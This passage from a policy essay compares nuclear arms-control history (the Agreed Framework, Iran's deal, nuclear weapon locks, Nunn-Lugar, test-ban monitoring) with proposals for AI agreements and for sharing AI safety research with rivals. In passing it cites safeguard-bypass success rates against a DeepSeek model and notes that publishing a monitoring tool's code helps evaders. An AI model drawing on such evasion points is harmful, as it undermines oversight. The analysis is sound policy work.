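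The American promises also had weak legal backing. Clinton (1994) pledged in *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* to use the "full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil. But the Framework was an executive agreement, which the Senate had not approved as a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* notes that Clinton depended on Congress to carry it out. Republicans won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing. Many of them opposed the deal, and there were recurring disputes over money for the oil.

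North Korea also undermined the deal. In the late 1990s it obtained centrifuge technology from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Centrifuges can enrich uranium for use in a bomb, as an alternative to plutonium. The freeze covered only plutonium facilities, but the Framework also committed North Korea to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that ruled out enrichment. In October 2002 American officials said that North Korean officials had admitted to an enrichment programme, which North Korea later denied. KEDO suspended oil deliveries the following month. In December North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors.

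The freeze had a lasting effect. North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which by American estimates could have made plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. Critics of the deal saw the secret centrifuges as proof that it had only rewarded North Korea for cheating. The more damaging flaw was that the Framework left about 8,000 used fuel rods in storage at Yongbyon. After the inspectors had gone, North Korea extracted enough plutonium from them for perhaps five bombs.

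### Withdrawal and sanctions

Article X of the NPT allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must describe those events, but nobody else has to accept the description. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. According to WISE International, after North Korea suspended that earlier withdrawal, Western lawyers considered it a full member, while its own government claimed that it had left and had only paused the effects for the sake of talks. The treaty's other members have never formally settled the question.

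Most arms control treaties have an exit clause. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and another to leave its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Because of the threat from Russia, five European states gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the ban on anti-personnel landmines. Few governments will permanently give up a means of defence, so a treaty without an exit would probably have fewer members.

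Leaving the NPT creates another problem, because a member can keep the reactors, material and training it acquired under the treaty. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged suppliers to require that their exports stay under safeguards after a withdrawal. India's agreement with the IAEA has a similar effect for listed plants. But such a rule is of little use once a government has expelled the inspectors, as North Korea did.

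North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006 and five more by 2017. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after the first test and tightened them repeatedly. The early sanctions targeted weapons, luxury goods, and specific people and firms. Sanctions in 2016 and 2017 banned most of the country's main exports, including coal and textiles, and limited its oil imports. North Korea's recorded exports fell by more than 80% in 2018.

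The tighter sanctions gave North Korea a reason to negotiate. At a summit in Hanoi in 2019 its leader, Kim Jong Un, offered to dismantle facilities at Yongbyon in return for relief from the main economic sanctions. President Trump refused because the offer left out other nuclear sites. North Korea kept its weapons and produced more. Enforcement relied heavily on China, North Korea's main trading partner. China, Russia and South Korea had all already opposed economic sanctions in 2003 (Congressional Research Service, 2003). In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that had monitored the sanctions.

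### The 2015 deal with Iran

In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. The Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium and then imposed several rounds of sanctions, as NIAC's *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy* recounts. The United States went much further by threatening foreign companies that traded with Iran.

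From 2012 these sanctions cut Iran's oil exports by about half, and serious negotiations followed in 2013. The sanctions probably helped bring about a deal, but the talks also succeeded partly because the United States dropped its demand that Iran give up enrichment altogether. The sanctions did not stop the programme while they were in force, and Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 during those years.

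Iran signed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Its main limits were on enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains 0.7%, most power reactors use 3% to 5%, and weapons typically need about 90%. The work gets easier as the percentage rises, so uranium at 60% has already had nearly all the work needed to reach 90%. Negotiators judged the limits by breakout time, the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, not including the further time needed to build it.

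| Measure | Allowed by the deal | Just before the attacks of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67%, for 15 years | Up to 60% |
| Enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kg of uranium, for 15 years | 9,874.9 kg of uranium |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, for ten years | Thousands more, many of them faster models |
| Estimated breakout time | At least a year, for ten years | One or two weeks, by a US estimate of 2024 |

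Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to open its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. Both sides acted much faster than the parties to the Agreed Framework had. Within six months Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage. Under the Security Council resolution reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the earlier UN sanctions would end once the IAEA had reported on Iran's initial steps, which it did in January 2016.

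The IAEA found that Iran kept to the deal's terms until 2018, according to a BBC Verify analysis carried by Enikos' *Συμφωνία ΗΠΑ-Ιράν* (2026). The only notable breaches were two small excesses of heavy water in 2016, which Iran corrected. Opponents objected more to the deal's time limits than to Iran's conduct. They feared that Iran would wait, grow richer and then enrich uranium on an industrial scale without breaking the deal. This fear had some basis, since the cap on centrifuges would have started to lapse in January 2026, but the limits on the stockpile and the enrichment level would have lasted until 2031.

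### How the deal broke down

Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. The five other powers stayed in the deal, but most large European companies left Iran because they did not want to lose access to American banks and customers. Iran kept to the deal's limits for about another year and then began to exceed them in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops. Iran began enriching uranium to 60% that April.

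The 2015 Iran nuclear deal protected the other powers against Iranian cheating much better than it protected Iran against an American change of mind. A "snapback" clause allowed any remaining participant to complain to the Security Council that Iran had seriously breached the deal. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not block them with a veto. Iran's only remedy if the United States broke its commitments was to stop meeting its own.

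The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% by 13 June 2025. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has made such material. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in an interview cited by Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* that the stockpile would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb. The IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003. By June 2025 the agency had also spent years asking about uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites.

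On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not cooperated with that investigation. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, two days before Iran and the United States were due to hold a round of talks. The United States struck three of the facilities on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, although the agency maintains that no state can suspend a safeguards agreement.

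Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on procedures for resuming inspections, and inspectors returned to several undamaged sites. The European powers had already triggered the snapback clause because, they said, Iran had not opened direct talks with the United States, resumed full cooperation with inspectors or explained what had happened to its stockpile. The UN sanctions returned on 28 September, freezing assets and banning arms sales. President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would stay in the NPT, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. But Iran stopped carrying out the Cairo agreement and formally ended it in November, after another critical vote by the IAEA Board.

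Talks between the United States and Iran resumed in Geneva in February 2026, with Grossi advising on verification. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, two days after the second round. The war that followed had killed more than 7,000 people by June, mostly in Iran and Lebanon, according to Republic World's *Trump Says Iran Deal Creates 'Wall To Nuclear Weapon'*. Iran attacked targets in the Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping.

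A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum, which Trump and Pezeshkian signed on 17 June. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) sets out its nuclear terms. Iran repeated its promise never to develop nuclear weapons and agreed to deal with its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to end all its sanctions, and the two sides gave themselves 60 days to negotiate the details. Fighting resumed within two weeks. On 8 July Trump declared the memorandum over, according to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian outlet Tabnak's version of the IAEA's latest report.

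### What inspectors can still account for

That report, dated 13 November 2026, contains very little that inspectors have been able to check. Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected sites in Iran almost daily. It now has access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which it visited twice in the three months before the report, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency cannot confirm the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. It therefore cannot conclude that Iran has kept its material in peaceful use, though Tabnak correctly points out that this does not prove Iran has diverted any.

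Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any uranium. The agency also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has. Grossi said in June that most people believed the uranium was still near Isfahan, where satellite pictures had shown regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex used to store it.

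Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the IAEA Board that his country would not give details of its materials and sites while others were bombing them, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. This objection is reasonable for a damaged plant, where unexploded bombs or contamination could also endanger inspectors. It is weaker for the ten declared facilities outside Bushehr that escaped damage in June 2025, some of which Iran opened to inspectors that autumn. But military action has followed soon after IAEA findings twice in 18 months, so Iran can plausibly argue that telling inspectors where its uranium is would also help its enemies target it.

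The IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to three, with Russia and China voting against. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) explains that new sanctions are unlikely because both countries can veto them. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Iran is already under heavy sanctions and has been through two bombing campaigns, so it is hard to see what another resolution would add.

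### Did pressure and force buy time?

Supporters of force can point to the damage it has done. The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known working enrichment plants, and Iran would need years to rebuild them at their former size. In 2007 Israel destroyed a secret reactor in Syria, which seems to have ended Syria's nuclear programme. Even if a strike only delays a programme, the delay may be worthwhile because the government may fall or change its mind in the meantime.

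It is unclear how long the attacks on Iran delayed its nuclear program, partly because they ended the inspections that could have measured the delay. Iran had already done most of the enrichment work on the missing 440.9 kilograms of uranium, and a small hidden plant might be enough to finish it. The IAEA's assessment in June 2026, after three months of war, contained no major changes, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026). By contrast, the 2015 deal kept breakout time at about a year while it lasted, and inspectors could confirm this.

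Iraq's experience suggests that force can backfire. Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began a much larger weapons programme in secret. Historians disagree about whether it would have done so without the attack. Syria's reactor was a single site that depended on North Korean help, whereas Iraq and Iran had thousands of trained people who could start again elsewhere.

The other objection to force is that it may give other countries a reason to keep or seek nuclear weapons. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later rebels overthrew and killed its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, with the help of NATO air strikes. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons. Iran's experience seems to support their reasoning, since it had no bomb and its enemies attacked it twice, both times while it was negotiating with the United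 States.

This argument is plausible but hard to test. North Korea could threaten Seoul with artillery long before it had a bomb, which helps to explain why the United States did not attack in 1994. Most countries without nuclear weapons face no such attack, and some governments may conclude from Iran's experience that starting a programme is what puts a country at risk. Iran has stayed in the NPT, and there is no public proof that it has decided to build a weapon. There is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that governments that have watched the United States abandon one deal and attack during talks on another have good reason to ask for more than a president's word.

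### Delay, exit and force in an AI agreement

Inspectors of an AI programme would have less evidence than the inspectors at Yongbyon did. Nuclear waste remains radioactive for centuries, so inspectors can use it years later to show that a declaration was false. A deleted training run leaves no such waste, and although electricity records might show that a data centre did more computing than its operator declared, somebody trustworthy would have to have made them at the time. Inspectors would therefore need to be in place early, and a country that joined late might never be able to prove what it had done before.

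An AI agreement could deliver rewards faster than a nuclear deal that promises reactors. A reactor takes many years to build, while a supplier can deliver chips in weeks or open access to computing abroad in a day. The two sides could therefore exchange small rewards for small steps without waiting a decade. A supplier can also cut off rented computing if the other side breaches the agreement. But a newly elected government in the supplier's country could end access without any breach. Because the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, a country might insist on owning its chips.

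Three months' notice would give a departing member time to train a new AI model while inspectors were still in the country. It could then leave with its chips, staff and models. A duty to keep imported chips under inspection after withdrawal would help only if the government continued to let inspectors in. The materials and equipment on a state's territory when it leaves matter more. North Korea still had its fuel rods in the country in 2003, whereas Iran had sent most of its enriched uranium abroad by 2018 and needed years to replace it. An AI agreement could likewise limit how many advanced chips each member holds at home.

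Some proposals for AI agreements would permit force against a dangerous project. A large data centre is probably an easier target than an enrichment plant under a mountain, and a country that imports its chips could not quickly replace them, so an attack might considerably delay the next model. It would do little about existing models, which are far easier to move and hide than Iran's uranium. The United States and China could not bomb each other's data centres without risking nuclear war, so in practice the threat of force would apply only to weaker countries. The threat could also make those countries less willing to tell inspectors where their data centres are.

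## Sharing safety technology with rival nuclear powers and AI developers

Sanctions and air strikes are of little use against a country as strong as the Soviet Union was or China is. American officials have sometimes settled for helping such rivals make their weapons less likely to go off by mistake or in the wrong hands. The rival doesn't have to join a treaty or admit inspectors in return. The United States offers this help out of self-interest, because an accident with another country's missile could kill Americans.

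### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. It blocks the circuit that arms the warhead until someone enters the right code, which senior commanders keep from the troops who handle the weapon. Early American versions were combination locks that engineers could add to existing weapons. Later ones are electronic, sit deep inside the warhead and can disable it after several wrong attempts. A thief or a mutinous officer would have to take the weapon apart to bypass them. PALs do not prevent every accident, since a fire might still set off the conventional explosive around the nuclear material. The warhead's design determines whether a nuclear explosion follows.

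In 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent unauthorized use, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. His officials wanted the Soviet Union to use them too, and that December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech. The United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). Both countries benefited, and early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

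China asked for the same help and did not get it. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts that Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen in 1982 and brought back a request for PAL technology. Energy Department officials told him that the NPT did not allow it. This reason was weak because the treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to acquire them, and China was already a recognised nuclear power. American secrecy law was probably a bigger obstacle.

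The United States also withheld PALs from Pakistan. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that militants might seize a Pakistani weapon. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Washington had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, but had decided against sharing the locks. Pakistani officials suspected that American equipment might contain a secret "kill switch". According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), American policymakers also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them, which could increase the overall risk.

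### Why the Soviet Union got help and China did not

The United States had thus helped the rival with the most missiles aimed at it and refused two much weaker states. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, compares these decisions and American help to Russia in the 1990s in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that the decisions differed because the technology had become more complex.

Hearing the idea behind a simple technology is most of the help an engineer needs to build it. A Soviet designer who learned that the Americans put combination locks on their warheads could build one without ever seeing theirs. By the 1990s these locks, called permissive action links (PALs), were part of a warhead's internal electronics, and making them work took tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers learn on the job and can't fully write down. Engineers pass on this knowledge by working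 together at length, which is risky when the work involves nuclear weapons. The Americans might reveal how to build a better warhead or defeat their own locks, and the other side might reveal weaknesses in its arsenal. Ding argues that experts can manage such exchanges only if earlier contact has taught them to trust each other. RAND draws the same lesson from the history of PALs, and concludes that a lack of earlier contact impeded sharing with China and Pakistan even though circumstances otherwise favoured it.

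Other explanations fit some of the cases. If the intensity of the rivalry had decided who got help, the Soviet Union should have been the last to get it, because McNaughton gave his speech two months after the Cuban missile crisis. The NPT explains Pakistan's case better than China's, because the treaty treats Pakistan as a state without nuclear weapons. The worry about readiness also fits Pakistan better, since China kept its small arsenal at low alert. Four cases are too few to rule out any of these explanations, and several may have worked together.

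### Paying to dismantle Soviet weapons

The United States gave the former Soviet states practical help as well as advice. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left about 30,000 nuclear weapons in four new countries. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to pay for securing and destroying many of them. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2022), the Nunn-Lugar programme also found civilian work for more than 22,000 former weapons scientists, who might otherwise have sold their skills abroad.

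By May 2013, the Nunn–Lugar programme had deactivated 7,616 warheads, out of about 13,300 in 1994, according to the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) from DTRA, the Pentagon agency in charge. It had also destroyed 33 ballistic missile submarines and sealed 194 nuclear test tunnels and holes. Kazakhstan gave up its last nuclear weapons in 1995, and Ukraine and Belarus followed in 1996 (Kozaryn, *DoD Helps Create Nuclear-Free Nations*, 1997). Carnegie estimates that the programme spent $8.79 billion in the four countries between 1991 and 2012. The wider American effort, across three government departments, grew from $400 million to over $1 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*.

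The money was not the only cause of these reductions. Arms control treaties already required Russia to destroy many of its missiles, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had promised to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons. But Russia was too poor in the 1990s to do the work quickly by itself. Critics in Congress objected that American aid let Russia spend more of its own money on new weapons. This claim is hard to disprove because governments can move money between budgets.

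Russia became less willing to accept help as it recovered. In October 2012 it refused to renew the agreement behind the programme. A narrower agreement the next year kept most of the nuclear security work but ended joint dismantling of missiles and bombers. Cooperation inside Russia stopped after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. This could not undo the destruction of missiles, but security measures such as locks, guards and training need continued maintenance.

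### The American and Chinese weapons laboratories

Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, hoped to build a similar relationship with China. American laboratories had trained Chinese specialists in accounting for nuclear material since 1984. When Hecker visited a civilian nuclear institute near Beijing ten years later, he still found security lax or non-existent. From talks with Chinese weapons scientists, he and his colleagues concluded that Chinese warheads were apparently not "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation at a single point of the conventional explosive could cause a significant nuclear explosion. China seemed to rely on careful handling to prevent such an accident.

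The Chinese scientists were keen to work on weapons safety, and Hecker recommended it to Washington. The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and nuclear safeguards, and officials from six agencies supervised it. They worried about espionage and about possible Chinese help to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 American and Chinese specialists spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting and tracking nuclear material.

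China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories because of espionage accusations. In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, a modern American warhead. A House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that China had stolen designs for the most advanced American warheads. The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the laboratory dismissed a Taiwanese-born scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with spying, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

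An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah took a more measured view of the damage. It found that China had obtained secrets by espionage and that these had probably sped up its weapons work, but that China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also said that laboratory contacts could be useful for safety, and urged the government to assess them. Hecker stresses that nobody has proved the spying took place at Los Alamos. He ran the laboratory and promoted the exchanges, so he is not a neutral witness, but he also calls Lee's security violations egregious.

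Both countries used the visits to learn about each other. Agnew brought back rock samples from the Chinese test site for Los Alamos to analyse, and three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 were associated with intelligence work. Hecker thinks the Chinese scientists cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories train people and organise research. That knowledge may have helped China more in the long run, so keeping classified documents out of the discussions would not have removed the risk of strengthening a rival.

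In 2004 the Chinese side offered to resume cooperation if Washington stated in writing that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial". Civilian institutions resumed work together and improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material before the 2008 Olympics. Chinese weapons scientists also continued to work with their Russian counterparts, on subjects closer to weapons design than to security. The United States had therefore lost much of its view into China's weapons complex without cutting China off from foreign expertise. NTI (2026) reports that rivalry has since derailed official contact on nuclear security too, although experts from both countries met unofficially near Beijing in July 2026.

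Hecker's history complicates Ding's explanation. By 1994 American and Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting each other for years and wanted to discuss weapons safety, but officials in Washington would not let them. Trust between experts may be necessary for sharing a complex technology, but it was not enough in this case.

### Which AI safety research could rivals share?

AI safety research ranges from forms for reporting accidents to methods of changing how a model behaves, and some of it is much riskier to share with a rival than the rest. Bucknall and colleagues examine four areas, asking whether joint work in each would advance AI capabilities, either everywhere or for the rival in particular. They also ask whether it would expose other sensitive information or give a malicious partner an opportunity to do harm.

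| Area | Advances capability? | Leaks secrets? | Creates openings for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely, if they only confirm what a developer already knows | Possibly, about chips or data-centre security | A hidden flaw could let a partner fake compliance |
| Protocols and best practice | Very little | Avoidable by choice of subject | No access to AI systems, but states may bend standards in their favour |
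| Shared infrastructure | Possibly, because the tools have many uses | Possibly, if it builds on national systems | Partners could misuse or tamper with it |
| Evaluations | Possibly, through methods that get the most out of a model | Yes for subjects such as cyberattacks, little for bias | Little from shared test questions, more from joint testing |

Verification technology is a good candidate for sharing because it mostly confirms claims, such as how much compute a training run used, without improving the model. Partners could guard against hidden flaws by developing the methods in public and paying outsiders to find mistakes.

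Protocols include common definitions of an AI incident, standards for protecting model files from theft, joint reviews of the scientific evidence, and safety frameworks, in which developers set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. The partners mainly write down what they all know already, so a rival learns little. The main danger is political, since governments have long used international standards to help their own companies.

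Shared infrastructure covers software and computing power. General testing software, such as the British government's Inspect, reveals little about national systems. A jointly owned computing cluster would be riskier, because a partner could use it to train harmful models, but partners would also find it easier to notice what a rival was doing on it.

Evaluations are more sensitive to share because a good test of a dangerous ability is designed to find the most a model can do. Developers can use the same techniques that draw out this performance in testing to improve their products. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" is useful in testing, and some developers have built it into their models' standing instructions. A test can also show a developer that wants a dangerous ability how close it is to achieving it. Rivals could more safely share tests for false or biased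 content, or basic research on why AI tests give unreliable results.

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas, though they do not advise against work on the other two. They leave the benefits of each area for later research, so their ranking is of limited use to a government. Protocols are safe to share largely because both sides already know their contents, so they may do little for a laboratory that lacks technical skill. A laboratory that cannot tell whether its model would help someone make a pathogen needs evaluation methods more than a common definition of an incident.

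### How much to tell a Chinese laboratory

RAND prefers to avoid technical subjects. It points out that developers can use human feedback to train a model towards almost any values, including Communist Party ideology, and can turn a test of hacking ability into training material. Research into the inner workings of models has in a few cases led to more efficient designs, which would particularly help Chinese developers, who have trouble buying advanced chips. RAND therefore suggests starting with risk-management protocols, "red lines" for dangerous behaviour and incident reporting. The United States could learn something too, because all three of the Chinese AI regulations in force in early 2025 required incident reporting.

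Several proposals from 2026 would share more. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, cite US government tests in which common methods of bypassing safeguards drew harmful answers from a 2025 model by the Chinese company DeepSeek 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American models. They want the two countries to discuss how to organise red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses; how to build filters that operate outside the model; and how to use harmless substitutes for real experiments to study whether AI helps people do dangerous laboratory work. Each side would withhold its most effective prompts, specialised biological knowledge and anything that required access to a model's inner workings. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, adds that the US government should consult the companies closely,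 since they know their products best.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, go further by proposing to share methods for making models do what their users intend, the kind of technical help that worries RAND. They want a regular exchange in which neither side makes its safety work conditional on the other's. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, has proposed a working group on how each country uses testing.

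Proposals agree more about sharing information on threats. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends sharing warnings of emerging dangers, while Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* supports sharing limited information about misuse and safety incidents. RAND favours similar incident reporting. Such warnings are probably the nearest thing in AI to the first PALs, because a developer can act on a short message. But the recipient of a detailed account of an attack also learns how to carry it out, so the sender would sometimes have to fix the weakness first or leave out the method.

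Testing skill is harder to pass on in this way. Knight and Singer distinguish between how to run a red team and what the team tries. This is a sensible security rule, but much of the skill may lie in the particular attacks. If Ding is right about tacit knowledge, general advice on organising a team will help a beginner only a little, and useful help will require experts to work together. AI researchers at least have a better starting point than weapons scientists had. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017 American researchers have collaborated more with researchers in China than with those in any other country, although most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author.

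Contact between academics may not reach decision-makers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that in both countries those who best understand model testing often lack authority, while officials with authority lack the expertise. China may also distrust an offer of safety technology. According to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Chinese state media accuse the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, says that China wants substantive technical discussions but has not publicly set out an agenda for them. A Chinese company might also suspect that an American monitoring tool contains a back door, much as Pakistan suspected American locks. Publishing the tool's code would reduce that suspicion but would also help anyone trying to evade it.

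### Could safer AI make a rival more dangerous?

American policymakers' worry about Pakistan also applies to AI. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage a driver to go faster. An army will keep an AI system it doesn't trust away from important decisions, but it might use a somewhat more reliable one that is still unsafe. Companies can also sell a reliable model to hospitals and power stations that would refuse an erratic one. Helping a rival with safety could therefore strengthen it and expose more people to its AI systems' mistakes.

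Sheehan replies that governments should compare a technique's effects on safety and capability. If it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he argues, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. The principle is reasonable, but nobody has an agreed way to measure either percentage, and the comparison ignores that developers may use a safer model more. If a technique cuts the chance of a serious accident in each use by 25%, but a rival developer then allows a third more uses, the rival gains a more useful system while the expected number of accidents stays the same.

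How much sharing safety technology would increase use depends on the kind of help. The objection is strongest for help with reliability, because a more reliable product is more attractive. Protecting model files against theft does little to attract customers, but it keeps a dangerous model away from criminals and other governments. Testing for dangerous abilities can even slow a developer down if a bad result postpones a release. The objection is therefore a good reason to choose carefully what to share rather than to share nothing.

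Another reply is that Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, tested 18 language models for seven kinds of extreme risk. Singer reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. Sharing basic tests with such an institute would give away little, but it would achieve less than helping a beginner. RAND accepts part of this argument but warns that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress became much faster.

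Some countries have no frontier programme and lack the staff to test the models they use. They are simpler to help, because help with testing is unlikely to turn them into competitors. A frontier developer is harder to help, because it may have commercial or military reasons to ignore what it learns. If shared tests showed that its new model could help someone make a pathogen, the developer could add safeguards, delay the release or release it anyway. The government that supplied the tests would have no say in the decision.

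## Detecting nuclear tests and AI data centres without a government's consent

A government that shares safety tests with a rival learns only the results the rival chooses to report. It can also watch from outside, using satellites, signals intelligence, trade records and informants. Diplomats use the term "national technical means" for a state's own monitoring tools. Outside observation works well for nuclear explosions because they shake the ground far beyond the country that sets them off. AI training produces no comparable signal, so observers have to look for the chips, buildings and electricity it needs.

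### A monitoring network for a treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions and opened for signature in 1996. According to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect, 188 states have signed it and 179 have ratified it. The treaty cannot take effect until all 44 states with nuclear technology that it names have ratified it, and nine have not. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

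The signatories built the monitoring network anyway. It uses four methods, and the CTBTO gives the number of stations for each:

- 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations measure shock waves in the ground, which are the main evidence of an underground test.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations pick up sound waves in the oceans. Sound carries so far under water that a few stations are enough.
- 60 infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound waves in the air.
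- 80 radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and half of them are also meant to detect radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out of a sealed underground test.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) detects nuclear tests with a network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Of these 337 facilities, 307 had been certified by late 2025, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. The CTBTO has nearly 300 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year.

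The stations send their measurements over a secure network to a data centre in Vienna (CTBTO, 2025). Analysts there compare the times at which a shock wave reached different stations to work out where and how deep it started. The relative strength of different types of seismic wave helps them tell an explosion from an earthquake. Within hours of a suspected test, every signatory receives the location, time, depth and magnitude, and can examine the raw data. Any radioactivity takes longer to reach the stations, and analysts use weather models to trace it back to a likely source. A small state with no satellites or seismologists abroad therefore has much of the same evidence as the United States. Each government then decides for itself whether someone has tested a weapon.

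### North Korea's tests and a disputed event in China

The CTBTO's monitoring network has no stations in North Korea, but it detected all six of the country's nuclear tests. As the network grew, analysts could locate the tests more precisely, narrowing the source to an area of 880 square kilometres in 2006, 265 in 2009 and 181 in 2013 (CTBTO, 2013). In 2013, 94 seismic and two infrasound stations recorded the test, and governments had the data before North Korea announced it (CTBTO). The 2006 test had a magnitude of 4.1 and the 2009 test 4.52, according to Scoop's *Initial Findings On The DPRK's Announced Test* (2009). The sixth test, in September 2017, registered at more than 100 stations with a magnitude of 6.1. Because the scale is logarithmic, this means about 100 times as much ground motion as in 2006.

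Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but a large enough chemical explosion would produce similar waves. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* explains that the organisation could class the event as nuclear only after finding matching radioactivity in the air. This evidence is not always available, because a well-sealed test may release very little gas. Monitoring stations found none after North Korea's 2009 test, and stations in Japan and Russia detected xenon only about two months after the 2013 test. An inspection on the ground might have settled the matter sooner, but the treaty does not allow inspections until it is in force.

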